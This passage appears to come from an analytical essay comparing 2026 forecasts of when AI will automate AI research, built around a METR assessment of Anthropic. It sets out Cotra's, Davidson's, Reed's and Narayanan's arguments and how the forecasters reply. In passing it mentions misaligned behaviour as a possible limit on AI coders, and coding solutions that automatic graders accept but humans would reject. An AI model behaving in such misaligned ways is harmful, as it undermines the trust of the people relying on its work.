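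METR's assessment of Anthropic surprised most forecasters. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Five days after the assessment, the AI Futures Project published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), in which it used the assessment to revise all its forecasts.

The update starts from METR's estimate of a doubling, about 80% of it due to AI, and derives a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Because speed-ups multiply, the natural calculation is $2^{0.8}\approx 1.7$, whereas adding 80% of the extra speed would give 1.8. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

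The forecasters then estimated the arrival of a SAR in several ways:

| Method | What it extends into the future | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | The speed-ups that researchers report | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
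| Uplift per ECI point | The growing speed-up that comes with each point on the index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop, assuming that software alone can sustain one | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only the simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given even odds of a SAR before 2029, and the others had expected it later.

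The agreement among the methods is less reassuring than it looks, because much of the evidence comes from one company over about a year. Lifland and colleagues say METR's assessment influenced them more than any other source, and the public evidence in it is mostly benchmark scores. METR also saw evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't tell how much the conclusion depends on the scores. The labor and automation methods don't need benchmarks, but they rely on what staff report and on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

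The filtered model's forecast depends heavily on the 1.7 figure. The filter keeps only simulations that reach this speed-up by November, and in most of those AI improves unusually fast. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up had been only 1.3, which the same calculation would convert to $1.3^{0.8}\approx 1.2$. When the forecasters added a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as a second condition, the predicted date became later.

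The group's comparisons with its own AI 2027 scenario have also changed quickly. In August it judged that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. In November it calculated that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Based on the length of real tasks that agents finish inside companies, Naam reaches almost the opposite conclusion. At 80% reliability, the scenario's time horizons were more than 110 times as long as those at OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicted.

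These findings can all be true. As Paleka argued, AI can make a laboratory much faster by helping its researchers, even if agents do badly on long tasks alone. But the forecasters use the laboratory's pace to predict when a SAR will arrive, and a SAR has to do the whole job without help. Naam's comparison is a reason to doubt that a SAR will follow a faster laboratory as quickly as the forecasters predict.

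### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra draws a more dramatic conclusion from the same assessment, arguing that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up human researchers by much more than twofold.

Cotra reasons that overall progress comes partly from larger training runs, which did not grow any faster, so software has to improve 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Software progress needs both labor and computing for experiments. If the two are equally important and only labor increases, the speed of software progress grows with the square root of labor, so labor has to grow 4- to 9-fold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. This brings her estimate to about tenfold, which she calls very uncertain.

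She compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which every Anthropic researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. If faster researchers build AI that speeds them up further, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Tenfold is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff reported in informal polls, but far above Kwa's 2.8-fold estimate, which is based on the company's code output. On Cotra's assumptions, 2.8 times the labor would make software progress only about 1.7 times as fast, and overall progress would speed up by less. Kwa used figures from the second quarter, so growth since then may explain some of the difference. If it doesn't explain all of it, either Kwa's estimate is too low or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

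In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that the assessment makes full automation look much closer, but treats whether progress will then explode as a separate question. An explosion needs a strong feedback loop, which Davidson divides into three stages. Each gain in AI capability has to add research labor, that labor has to add useful research effort, and that effort has to produce further gains in capability.

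The assessment suggests that the first stage is much stronger than Davidson had thought, and the third somewhat stronger. It provides little evidence about the second. The pace of progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the most extreme form of the bottleneck objection. Davidson finds it more plausible that a shortage of compute would stop the acceleration at several times the current pace, and a doubling is too small to test this. Davidson thinks an explosion "could still go either way" and is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project is.

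### Shallow and deep improvements

The feedback loop might also stall because AI runs out of the kind of improvement it can make. *An apple-picking model of AI R&D* (Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, 2026) develops this idea by comparing improvements to apples on a tree, where shallow ones, such as better settings, hang lower than deep ones, such as a new kind of model. An AI that can make only shallow improvements will use them up very quickly. Progress will look spectacular, then stall until someone finds a deeper improvement. In Jaffe and Sherburn's summary, the acceleration can sustain itself only if AI proposes new ideas, beyond incremental optimization.

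The NanoGPT speedrun shows why a benchmark could miss the problem. Most of its speed-up came from shallow and moderate ideas, so an AI that could find all of those immediately would have looked like an extraordinary researcher. But some of those ideas may have become possible only after a deeper one.

TasteVal has the same weakness. The models it tested invented nothing, so the fast trend may reflect growing skill at shallow and moderate work. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the trend could slow if further progress requires deeper ideas. But the human experts invented nothing on those tasks either, and the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows that AI can find a new construction when it has an exact checker. No one has yet tested at a large scale whether AI can find the deeper ideas in AI research.

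### The Goodhart singularity

Reed (2026) accepts in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI may automate AI research, but denies that superintelligence in other fields would quickly follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed argues that an AI improving itself inside a data center can only optimize for tests, so its scores would rise but the improvement would not carry over to the outside world.

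The argument starts from the claim that AI gets good at what it can practice. Programming was easy for AI to learn because the internet holds an enormous amount of code, which is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet holds only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example would not solve this, because the relevant examples don't exist.

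Reed thinks an AI could not simulate them either. It has no way to tell whether a simulation of an unfamiliar job is accurate, and some facts, such as what customers will want, don't exist until real people make choices. Reed notes that even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular coding test. Companies would therefore have to put AI to work throughout the economy and learn from the results, which takes time.

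Much of Reed's case consists of analogies, and Reed warns readers to expect bombastic claims. The case is also stronger for some fields than for others, and it applies only partly to AI research, because a laboratory can use its own models every day and see whether the next ones are better. A forecast of a SAR in 2027 could therefore hold even if Reed is right, but a forecast of TED-AI a few months later would not.

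Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the same point against the November update. METR measured the automation of AI research at one company, so we can't infer from its findings how easily a SAR would become superhuman at everything else. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often dispute this step. In the AI Futures Model, the step is one more milestone of AI research, and the group describes the conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough.

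### The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They also take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on AI's capabilities.

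There is good evidence that a gap exists, but less evidence that it is growing. METR's graders saw models get clearly better within a year at designing evaluations, a task no program can score. In TasteVal, hiding the score reduced an older and a newer model's results by similar proportions. Both findings are compatible with a gap that widens slowly, stays the same or narrows.

Narayanan had objected in September to forecasts based on Anthropic's chart of how much research AI leads, arguing that automating tasks is different from automating the whole process, and that even automating the whole process is different from speeding up progress, let alone causing an intelligence explosion. Narayanan cited software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. Narayanan expects AI to take over whatever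 people can specify as a task, leaving people the work in between, which is essential but hard to specify.

METR's assessment weakens one step in this argument, since a company that automated many tasks did progress faster. It doesn't settle whether people will still be needed for the work in between. The November update extends Anthropic's chart to a SAR in late 2027, while Narayanan expects no sudden change even as AI comes to lead nearly every task. Narayanan doesn't base this expectation on the poor results of the shadow evaluations, because agents might soon overcome those limitations.

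### How the forecasters reply

The forecasters have considered many of these objections. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that AI had overcome a series of supposed limits in the previous ten years. The two limits that seemed more serious to him were that AI learns little on the job and that it needs far more data than people do. But a company could learn from all the agents its customers use, and AI that speeds up research could help find the missing methods.

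This reply concedes Reed's point that AI will learn from wide use. It differs from Reed on whether current use is already wide enough, and on how much of what an AI learns in one field can help it in another.

The forecasters also adjust their dates by hand for problems the model leaves out. In August, Lifland moved his dates later because of possible data shortages and unknown errors. Halstead thought unreliable reasoning and misaligned behavior might limit AI coders even if their technical skill kept growing. He also set a minimum of six months between an Automated Coder and TED-AI in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for unknown delays.

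Adjustments like these are guesses, but so are the critics' estimates of how long the obstacles will last. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a middle position, putting the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks some people overreacted to METR's assessment by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation, but that giving it no significant chance is also a clear mistake.

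### Which forecasts depend on the charge

If success on hard, scored tasks is weak evidence of the judgment that open-ended research requires, some takeoff forecasts would change much more than others.

| Forecast | What it mainly depends on | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps speeding up coding and efficiency work | Results that companies already use | Almost nothing |
| An Automated Coder by about 2028 | Time horizons, uplift and revenue | Some delay, because much real coding is hard to check |
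| An 88% chance of a taste-only singularity | TasteVal's scored experiments | A fall toward the earlier 51%, or below it |
| A SAR in 2027 | METR's assessment and the trend in scores | A later date, though the faster pace at Anthropic would still need an explanation |
| A software explosion after full automation | Past growth in software and research effort | Nothing in the condition itself, but full automation would come later |
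| TED-AI before 2028 | All of the above, plus progress in other fields | The largest delay |

The bottleneck charge would affect a different set of forecasts, those about progress after a SAR arrives. If chips are the limit, progress would level off soon after that, even if the SAR arrived on time and had excellent judgment. TasteVal's results make this somewhat less likely, because better taste gets more out of each chip. But if the best ideas show their value only in very large models, even a researcher with perfect taste would have to wait for enough compute to test them.

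Even if either objection is correct, AI progress would still be faster than before. Davidson points out that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if it never caused an intelligence explosion. A company that stayed at twice its earlier speed would make ten years of progress at the old pace in five years.
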